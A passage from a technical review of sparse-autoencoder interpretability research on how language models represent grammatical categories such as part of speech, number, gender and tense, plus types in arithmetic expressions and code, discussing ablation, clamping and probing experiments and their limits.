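| Mean projection | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| LEACE | 48.2% | 56.5% |

With the original procedure, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did, so the large drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the property. Accuracy still fell with the two gentler methods, but only by about 9 to 12 points.

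Mean projection also helps explain how a category can be spread over many latents and still be simple to remove. The averages of 12 categories differ along at most 11 directions, and once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can do better than guessing. Removing 11 directions is therefore enough to stop a linear probe from detecting any of 12 tags, even if an autoencoder spreads them over hundreds of latents. This is true of any 12 labels, including arbitrary ones, so the small number of directions doesn't show that the labels are natural units for the model.

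### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

For latents, the most detailed causal evidence concerns agreement, as in "the dog is" and "the dogs are". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They looked for the latents that influence the form of the verb, using pairs of inputs that differ only in the number of the subject. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measure m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent a is

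$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The model runs on "The teacher" with the latent set to its value on "The teachers". If m rises from −2 to −0.5, the latent's effect is 1.5. Testing every latent this way would take too long, so the team estimated most effects from the slope of m at ten points between the latent's two values.

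The latents with the largest effects form a circuit. To see how much of the behaviour a circuit C explains, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole preference for the correct verb, and 0 means that it reproduces none of it. Averaged over four sentence types, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while a circuit of single neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating only a few nodes of the latent circuits was enough to eliminate the model's ability to choose the right form.

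Some of these nodes are error terms rather than latents. Each error term stands for an autoencoder's whole reconstruction error at one token. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, so the latents don't carry all of the relevant information. The scores also leave out the earliest layers, where many nodes respond to specific tokens and so don't carry over to sentences with other words.

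The advantage of latents over neurons may be smaller than it first seemed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites a recent finding that circuits built from MLP activations can be as sparse as those built from latents. The circuits seem fairly robust, since *RelP* (2025) uses a different method of estimating effects and also finds agreement circuits among the latents that Marks and colleagues trained.

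Marks and colleagues examined in detail the circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some latents in the first layers respond to whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verb forms. Others respond to the beginning of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. Mostly the same latents appear in the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars". This circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it describes about a fifth of the behaviour.

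The experiment by Marks and colleagues would miss a noun latent even if Pythia depended on one. "Teacher" and "teachers" are both nouns, so a noun latent would have about the same value on each and an indirect effect close to zero. Replacing latents outside the circuit with their averages wouldn't reveal it either. The averages are taken separately for each position, and the same position always holds a noun in these sentences, so a noun latent would keep roughly its correct value. Marks and colleagues explain how the model chooses between two forms of a verb after it has already reached a point where a verb belongs.

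### One latent for the plural

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, by Solinsky and Pakhomov, tests individual latents over a wider range of verbs. Their measure, B, combines the model's preference for the singular form over the plural across 367 verbs, so that it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of "is" and "are". They swapped a latent's value between paired singular and plural sentences and calculated how much of the difference the swap accounted for. For the plural sentence, this is

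$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{swapped}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If B is −2 for the plural sentence, 2 for the singular one and 0 after the swap, the strength is 0.5. These are the results for the strongest latent in each model's input vectors. The first number in each cell is for making a plural noun singular, and the second is for the reverse.

| Position of the noun | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
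|---|---|---|---|
| "The **dogs** in the park" | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| "The **dogs** that the woman sees" | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| "The woman that the **dogs**" | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

A single latent can account for a third or more of the difference between a singular and a plural subject, and in some sentences nearly all of it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents that almost all mark the plural. They conclude that the singular is the default in these models and the plural is an addition to it. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural worked better than adding it, but the opposite was mostly true of Llama's strongest latent.

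Gemma and Llama each had one dominant plural latent and a few weaker ones. Pythia had several of similar strength, which favoured different kinds of noun. One was most active on people and organisations ("workers", "families"), and another on objects ("lamps", "trucks"). So one model can split a grammatical property by meaning while another keeps it mostly unified. However, all of these latents come from input vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. They show that the models use something many plural word forms have in common, but not that the models work out from context whether a word is plural.

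The same study has an unusually clear case of a misleading clamp. In sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", latent 961 in Pythia's fifth MLP follows the number of "woman" when the model is left alone. But when Solinsky and Pakhomov raised the latent at the end of these sentences, plural verbs became consistently more likely, as if the latent made the verb agree with "dogs". Pythia can respond to this latent, but it doesn't use it for that agreement.

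Ablation gave better evidence about another latent, number 429 in the attention output of the same layer. In a phrase such as "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but Pythia also copies information about the plural "boys" onto the later words. Removing latent 429 from the last word increased the preference for a singular verb. The latent thus contributes to a mistake the model tends to make in normal use, so the model probably does use it when generating text.

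The experiments come closest to part of speech in the vectors Pythia uses to score output words. One latent there, number 3016, promotes "delivers", "arises", "learns", "mediates" and dozens of other singular present-tense verbs that share no topic, so it acts on a large class of words defined by part of speech, number and tense. According to Solinsky and Pakhomov, plural subjects affect the verb mainly by suppressing this latent. They did not find out what activates it by default, which they say would require comparing sentences that need a verb next with sentences that don't.

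Their measure is also unsuited to finding a latent that controls part of speech. It penalizes any change in the total probability of verbs, which counts as a side effect in a study of grammatical number. It would therefore penalize a latent for making the model write a noun in place of a verb, which is the effect of interest here.

### Number, gender and tense in translation

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), who found the multilingual latents described earlier, tested whether latents for number, gender and tense have the same effects in several languages in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained probes for each property in up to 23 languages, using the sum of a sentence's activations at the middle layer. For each language and property, they kept the 32 latents that most influenced the probe. Up to half of these latents were the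 same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

Ablating every latent shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' performance for Llama-3-8B to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so the probes rely on a fairly small set of latents. These results are weak evidence about generation, because the team chose the latents for their influence on the probes and then tested the ablations on those same probes.

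Their translation experiment does test generation. Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the team clamped one latent, for example to turn the present tense into the past. They then fed the translation back into the model without the clamp and checked whether the probe's label had flipped. They used 64 sentences per setting. Clamping a single latent often flipped the label, but for some properties it often failed. The labels from probes for other properties rarely changed, which suggests that the effects were fairly specific.

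This is good evidence that directions for number, gender and tense can control what a large model writes. However, the clamp was far from normal conditions. The team set each latent to a multiple of its highest value on 20 million tokens of text and chose the multiple that worked best. They also noticed that some latents that strongly affected the probes had little effect on what the model wrote. Selecting a latent by its influence on a probe, and not simply by the words on which it is active, therefore does not guarantee that it will change the property in the model's writing.

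### Scoring representation and control separately

Since one of these two abilities can be present without the other, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) scored them separately in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*. They chose 18 phenomena from a linguistics textbook, covering phonetics, phonology, morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics, and searched for matching latents in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For each phenomenon, they wrote sentences that have it and similar sentences that don't.

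The representation score combines sufficiency (how often introducing the phenomenon activates the latent) with necessity (how much the latent's activity depends on the phenomenon's presence). The best latents scored very highly.

| Phenomenon | Layer | Representation score |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 100.0 |
| Plural noun | 12 | 99.4 |
| Noun for a person who does something, such as "teacher" | 12 | 96.9 |
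| Intransitive verb | 17 | 94.9 |
| Transitive verb | 17 | 94.7 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 92.4 |

The three kinds of verb are the closest of these to part of speech, but they are subdivisions of a single part of speech. A latent for verbs in general would not separate transitive from intransitive verbs. The scores for verbs are multiples of 2.5% before the team combines them, which suggests about 40 sentences per phenomenon. The autoencoders have about eight million latents in total, so a search could easily find one that responds to some other difference between two small sets of sentences, such as whether a noun comes right after the verb.

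For the intervention score, Jing and colleagues set the latent to 0 and, in a separate run, to 10. A language model then judged whether the phenomenon had disappeared from the text or appeared in it. They repeated both runs with 25 random latents from the same layer. If $P_T$ and $P_R$ are the success rates of ablation with the target latent and the random ones, and $Q_T$ and $Q_R$ are the rates for the setting of 10, then

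$$E_{abl} = \frac{P_T - P_R}{P_T}, \qquad E_{enh} = \frac{Q_T - Q_R}{1 - Q_R}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, with a penalty when either is negative. This sensibly requires a latent to work in both directions to score well. But the ablation formula can give a tiny effect a high score. If the target latent removes the phenomenon from 3% of texts and the random ones from 1%, $E_{abl}$ is 0.67, the same as if the rates were 60% and 20%. So the success rates are at least as important as the score.

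The team found that changing a small set of latents may have little effect on the output. They suggest this is because several latents in different layers represent the same phenomenon, which may also be one reason clamping the adjective latent failed in the artificial grammar.

### Latents for single words

The closed classes in Llama may be mostly collections of latents for words like "the" and "and", so it matters whether models use such latents. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents tied to a single word in six models, including GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, the score fell significantly more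 than when they ablated random latents of similar strength.

The size of the effect depended on the kind of word.

| Kind of word | Number of latents | Average change in the word's score | Share changed by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Other nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |

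Latents for single function words, which include determiners and conjunctions, had more than three times the effect of latents for single nouns. The change of −0.220 for function words lowers the odds of a word by about 20%, and the change of −0.063 for nouns lowers them by about 6%. This difference fits the idea that word-form latents matter more in closed classes, though the comparison mixes models and layers.

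The table doesn't show how the model uses a word's grammar. After "the", a competent English model gives high probability to nouns and adjectives and almost none to another "the". Cho and colleagues measured the score of the word itself, but a test of grammar would measure whether nouns become less likely after "the" when its latent is off. The effect may also be partly mechanical, because subtracting a vector that resembles a word's own vector can lower that word's score directly. The team checked this with control latents that resembled word vectors equally closely, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

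Their comparison of autoencoders is relevant to every null result in this area, because a latent for a noun could have no effect in one autoencoder while a latent for the same noun has an effect in another. With one family of autoencoders for Llama, the ablated word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, as measured at the same layer, which suggests that other latents made up for the loss. For Gemma 2, the figure was 62–71%. Even on the same Gemma model, latents for the same words had different effects in different types of autoencoder. Latents for whole categories may well vary at least as much.

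### Fluency and random latents

Clamping can also change the grammar of a model's output simply by breaking the model. If raising a supposed noun latent makes the model write "dog dog dog dog", every word is a noun, but this is not evidence that the latent represents nouns. Brinkmann and colleagues found that clamping to extreme values made Llama repeat one token indefinitely. They reduced the problem by clamping only the last position at each step. Their check for side effects covered other grammatical properties, so a translation could pass it and still lose some of its meaning.

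Solinsky and Pakhomov avoid much of this by measuring next-word probabilities instead of having the model generate text. Their score also penalizes interventions that make both forms of a verb much more or less likely. This method is good at detecting small, specific effects, but it can't show whether the model would go on to complete the sentence. The most convincing evidence for a claim about generation would be an intervention that changes the next word and still leaves normal text after it.

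Random latents can be a weak baseline here, as in the test of Llama's 498 latents, because most are inactive on any given token, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. The random ablations of Jing and colleagues may therefore have so little effect that ablating almost any active latent would have more. Setting a random latent to 10 is a fairer test, but 10 may be ordinary for one latent and extreme for another. Cho and colleagues dealt with this by choosing random latents whose average activation was between half and twice that of the target.

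Solinsky and Pakhomov studied an attention head that helps to carry number from the subject to the verb. They ablated 1,024 latents in the head, one at a time, and about 11.0% of them reduced the connection between subject and verb by more than half. When they did the same with 1,024 random vectors, 11.6% had that effect. Without this baseline, the first result might have suggested that the head has more than a hundred latents for agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov gave up on using these latents to explain the head.

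### Clamping a noun

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have clamped a latent for nouns, verbs or adjectives in a model of natural language and reported what the model wrote, though the search behind this claim was brief and could have missed a study. Bondielli and colleagues chose their groups of latents in Llama using a probe and a coverage score, neither of which depends on the latents' effects. The evidence that models use part of speech in natural language therefore comes mainly from BERT and from removing whole subspaces. Most of the evidence that models use grammatical latents concerns number, gender and tense.

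A method from another task could help fill this gap. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They used labelled sentences to calculate a vector for each name, taking the average activation when that name is the answer and subtracting the average over all sentences. They then tested how well these vectors and the latents of several autoencoders could change the model's answer. Some autoencoders trained on sentences from this task did about as well as the vectors. The vectors show how large an effect is possible, which makes a weak result from the latents easier to interpret.

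The same comparison would work for a word like "drink". After "She wanted to drink", the model should predict something like "water", and after "She wanted the drink", something like "that". An experimenter could take the noun latents' values from "the drink", put them on the word in "to drink", and measure whether the next-word predictions shift toward words like "that". Latents tied to the word form couldn't explain such a shift. The benchmark would be a vector calculated from other, labelled words by subtracting the average verb activation from the average noun activation. If this vector changed the predictions and the latents did not, the autoencoder would have missed a direction that affects the model's predictions. If neither changed them, the result would not count against the autoencoder.

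## What the latents show about types

A type is a property that different words share and that determines what they can combine with. Menon and colleagues looked for part-of-speech latents in their English fragment because their results on a simpler language of arithmetic expressions had suggested that a model must represent types.

### Adjectives as functions

In categorial grammar, every word has a type that states how it combines with its neighbours. *Gaussianity and typicality in matrix distributional semantics* (2019) gives the standard treatment of adjectives. With n as the type of nouns, an adjective has the type n → n, a function that takes a noun and returns something that is again of type n:

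$$\underbrace{\text{loyal}}_{n \to n}\ \underbrace{\text{dog}}_{n}\ \Rightarrow\ \underbrace{\text{loyal dog}}_{n}$$

Because "loyal dog" has the same type as "dog", another adjective can combine with it to form "old loyal dog". Verbs are functions too. Steedman, who developed a version called combinatory categorial grammar, writes the type of "likes" as (S\NP)/NP. The verb takes a noun phrase on its right and then one on its left to form a sentence.

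These types are much finer than part-of-speech tags. In *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017), the verbs "smile", "build" and "seem" each have a different type. According to *Something Old, Something New* (2021), one such grammar of English has around 1,300 types, compared with about 50 tags in the original Penn Treebank, a corpus of news text.

Types also group words differently than tags do. The noun "stone" in "stone wall" takes a noun and gives a noun, as the adjective "old" does, but the adjective "afraid" cannot. So a model could represent types well and still have no latent that matches the tag ADJ as a whole. Some of Llama's 81 adjective latents may follow narrower types, but Bondielli and colleagues compared them only with the 17 tags. Someone could test this by repeating their search with CCGbank, a version of the Penn Treebank that labels each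 word with its categorial type.

Even in the artificial fragment of English, tags don't correspond exactly to types. An adjective plus a noun makes a complete noun phrase in the fragment, which can't take another adjective, so the fragment's "adjectives" have the type that "the" has in English. Nouns and pronouns differ only in that a noun can follow an adjective. Exactly the same words can follow either one, so distinguishing them after reading them wouldn't help the model predict what comes next. That may be another reason the published correlations leave out both nouns and pronouns.

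### Counting the expressions still to come

The arithmetic language has ten digits and nine operators. Three operators are unary (they take one argument), three are binary and three are ternary. An expression is either a digit or an operator followed by its arguments, each of which is itself an expression. Since the operator always comes first, the language needs no brackets.

One counter is enough to check a sequence. It holds the number of expressions still needed, starts at 1 and changes with each symbol t according to the symbol's arity a(t), the number of arguments it takes:

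$$c_i = c_{i-1} + a(t_i) - 1, \qquad c_0 = 1$$

A binary operator begins one needed expression and requires two more, so it adds 1 to the counter. A digit takes no arguments, so it subtracts 1. The counter changes as follows for a binary operator, a unary operator and two digits.

| Symbol | Change | Expressions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 |
| Binary operator | +1 | 2 |
| Unary operator | 0 | 2 |
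| Digit | −1 | 1 |
| Digit | −1 | 0 |

The sequence is complete when the counter reaches 0.

Menon and colleagues found a latent that is active when exactly one more expression is needed, which in the example is after the first digit. Its correlation with that condition is 0.972. The latent comes from an autoencoder with 256 latents that kept only 16 active at a time, compared with 128 for the autoencoder with the adjective latent.

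The team inferred from this latent that the model keeps a counter. The model has to distinguish operators by arity to update the counter, so its activations should contain what the team calls an implicit "type". A word's part of speech also determines what it can combine with, so the same reasoning applies to parts of speech.

### Whether the model has to count

The study also describes an algorithm that finds the same positions without an explicit counter. The algorithm reads from left to right and marks every unary operator it reaches. At a binary operator, it jumps to the last symbol of the first argument and marks that symbol instead. At a ternary operator, it jumps to and marks the last symbol of the second argument. In the example, the first argument of the binary operator consists of the unary operator and the first digit, so the algorithm marks that digit, as the counter does.

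The team thinks this procedure is too convoluted to be the one the model uses. This is a weak reason to reject it, because convoluted code isn't necessarily hard for a neural network. A stronger reason is that the procedure requires identifying where an argument ends. A model that reads from left to right can do this only by tracking what is still missing, which is roughly what the counter does.

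The model's output is better evidence for counting than the latent is. Two digits complete a sequence that needs two more expressions, but not one that needs three. Over 99% of the sequences this model wrote were valid, so it must carry information that distinguishes these cases, though not necessarily as a single number.

A transformer can compute such a number. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, show how for Boolean expressions written in the same notation. Each symbol contributes a number set by its arity, and an attention head averages these contributions over everything read so far, which gives the counter divided by the length of the text so far. If a start marker supplies the initial 1, the averages for the example are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.25 and 0.

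Of the small transformers trained on Boolean expressions of up to 50 symbols, the best received no explicit information about position and was still 99.8% accurate on expressions of 101 to 150 symbols. Across the counting languages studied, the trained models' internal activations correlated strongly with the construction.

### Why clamping the latent changed nothing

To test whether the model uses its latent, Menon and colleagues gave it four unfinished ten-symbol sequences, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. They clamped the latent at its highest observed value, at the negative of that value, and at zero. They expected a high value to make the model write only one more expression and a low value to make it write several or stop at once, or the reverse. In all twelve runs, the model wrote exactly the number required.

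Twelve runs is a small sample. Even if the clamp spoiled 22% of sequences, all twelve would come out right about one time in twenty.

A bigger problem is that the latent separates "one more" from "two more", a difference that hardly matters for predicting the next symbol. As long as anything is missing, the next symbol begins a new expression, and its probabilities under the grammar are the same whether one expression is missing or eight. The prediction changes only when the counter reaches 0 and the text should end.

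The expected effect of the clamp was therefore somewhat misconceived. If the second block used this latent as a sign that the sequence was unfinished, holding it high should have kept the model from ever stopping. The model stopped on time, which is evidence against that use of the latent. But it is hardly evidence that the model doesn't count, because a model that counts needs to detect 0, not 1.

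A more promising latent to clamp is the one that marks the last token, which the team found in an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. If the model uses this latent, raising its activation halfway through an expression should end the text early, but the study doesn't report such a test.

### A separate number for each symbol

The algorithms with and without a counter both treat operators according to arity, so the model must also do so in some way. But the three binary operators need not have anything in common in the activations.

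Suppose each of the 19 symbols has its own vector e of length 1, at right angles to all the others. An attention head could read them with the weights

$$w = \sum_t \big(a(t) - 1\big)\, e_t, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w \cdot e_t = a(t) - 1$$

The head would then add the right number for every symbol and count perfectly, but the vectors for two binary operators would be no more alike than those for a binary operator and a digit. The model would have stored a separate number for each symbol, and 128 dimensions are more than enough for that.

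The model may well have a shared variable for arity, but even then the autoencoder might not have a latent for each type. The counter needs only one direction, with values of −1 for digits, 0 for unary operators, 1 for binary and 2 for ternary. A latent along this direction is active on every token whose value is past some threshold, so it could single out digits or ternary operators, which are at the ends, but not binary operators. The team lists no arity latents for the arithmetic language, although the inference could have been tested most directly there.

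Parts of speech also don't form a scale like this, so arity is a loose guide to how a model would represent them. The arithmetic results were a good reason to look for an adjective latent, but they didn't guarantee one existed.

### What would establish a type

To show that a model has a type, an experimenter would have to find one variable through which different words of a class affect the rest of the computation. Swapping the variable's value between two words should change what each word can combine with, without changing the model's other behaviour. The variable should also take the right value on words the model has just learned.

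The arithmetic language suits this test because it has three operators of each arity. An experimenter could estimate the direction that separates two of the binary operators from two of the ternary ones, then replace the remaining binary operator's component along that direction with the remaining ternary operator's. If the variable is shared, the model should write one more expression than before. If the model stores each operator separately, neither of the remaining two has a component along the direction, and the swap does nothing.

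Adding the average difference between ternary and binary operators to an activation wouldn't be enough. With the weights w above, this difference contributes 2 − 1 = 1, so the count would rise by one even in a model that stores every symbol separately.

No study of part-of-speech latents has met this standard. The adjective latents that Menon and colleagues trained with their causal loss come closest, because raising them made nouns more common, but the team did not swap them between words or try them on a new adjective. Kim and Smolensky did use new words, but they did not identify a variable inside BERT responsible for its success.

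### Words bound to positions

Perhaps the basic unit is neither the word nor its category, but a word in a particular role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe activations as sets of fillers bound to roles. In "the actor will see the chef", the filler "actor" has the role of subject, "see" the role of verb and "chef" the role of object. With a vector f for each filler and r for each role, the activation is approximately

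$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all products between the entries of the two vectors, and vec turns that table into one list. W and b fit the result to the model's activations. "Actor" has the same vector f whether it is the subject or the object.

If models work this way, a natural set of latents has one for each word in each role, such as "actor as subject". Zhang and McCoy calculated such an autoencoder from the fitted vectors instead of training it. Their sentences used five verbs and 77 occupations, each as both subject and object, which makes 159 latents. Across six models, these autoencoders accounted for an average of 96% of the variation in the activations. On Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, 95% of the time a latent was more active on a sentence with its word in its role than on a sentence without that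 word in that role. A trained top-k autoencoder reached 94%.

On this account, nouns would be spread over many latents because the model binds each word to its role, and changing the autoencoder's width would make little difference to that. This account can't fully explain Llama, whose adjective latents each respond to more than 20 word forms on average. The two studies also looked at different activations. For language models, Zhang and McCoy analysed latents at the full stop of each sentence, since the activation there reflects the whole sentence, while Bondielli and colleagues used each word's own position.

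They also swapped activations between sentences. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "actor". Copying in the relevant activation from a matching sentence about a linguist makes it continue with "linguist". A change calculated only from the vectors for "actor", "linguist" and the subject role had nearly the same effect. The two sets of results correlated above 0.999 in all three models tested.

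A claim about types needs this kind of intervention, but this one swaps one noun for another. A word's role is its place in the sentence, while its type determines which roles it can fill. Every subject in these sentences is a noun, so anything that nouns have in common would be the same in every sentence, and the fit could absorb it into the constant b. Sentences that use words like "drink" as both nouns and verbs would be more informative.

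### Types in code

Programming languages have explicit types. A function's type signature specifies what it takes and returns, much as n → n does for adjectives. Programmers can also give a variable almost any name, so a latent that tracks types in code can't simply respond to particular words.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes autoencoders with up to 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Its examples include latents that track type signatures. It gives more detail on a related latent, which is active on the names of functions that add numbers. This latent responds to the name "bar" if the code defines "bar" to add or to call another function that adds, but not if the code defines it to multiply. When the team clamped this latent on code without any addition, the model behaved as though it had been asked to add.

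So one latent can apply to newly defined names and also change the output, which is much of what a type requires. But this latent tracks something narrower than a type, because it distinguishes addition from multiplication even though both take two numbers and return one.

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) studied how StarCoderBase, a model trained on code, fills in missing type annotations. Harmless edits could mislead it. In one program, renaming the variable "config" to "__tmp0" made it predict "Repository" instead of "dict". Lucchetti and Guha averaged the difference in activations between prompts the model got right and edited versions it got wrong, then added this vector to the model's activations. This corrected 90% of the errors caused by renaming types in Python and 75% in TypeScript. Vectors calculated from one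 language also worked in the other.

Each vector is an average over programs with many different missing types, so it can't specify which type is correct. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that it steers the model back to predicting a type. Information about the particular type must come from the rest of the activation.

*TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) looked for that information by training linear probes on two code models, CodeLlama-7B and SantaCoder-1.1B. Each program defines two functions that accept different types of argument, then calls one of them with the end of its name hidden. The probes had to identify the types of the argument and the result, each from eight possibilities. For probes trained on Python without type annotations, the highest possible selectivity score (accuracy above the random-label control) is 87.5.

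| What the probe predicts | CodeLlama | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Argument type, in Python | 84 | 85 |
| Argument type, in Python with misleading names | 61 | 76 |
| Argument type, in Java | 47 | 73 |
| Result type, in Python | 44 | 40 |

Probes can recover the argument's type well, even when a variable is named after the wrong type. Some of what they learn also carries over to Java, although Java has different syntax for lists and declarations.

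The scores for the result type matter more for the comparison with grammar, because working out what a function returns when applied to an argument is the same kind of step as combining "loyal" with "dog". Adding back the chance level of 12.5% gives accuracies of about 56% and 52%. These are less impressive than they look, because a probe that could detect the return types of both functions in the program but chose between them at random would also be right about 56% of the time, if return types are evenly spread. Scores were much higher in Java and annotated Python, up to 91, but there the result type appears just before the call, so the model can copy it.

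Gorgone and Carcassi did not test whether the models use these types, and they suggest sparse autoencoders and patching as the next step. The effect of patching would be easy to see in their programs. If an experimenter replaces an integer argument's type component with that of a string, a model that uses these types should call the function that accepts strings.
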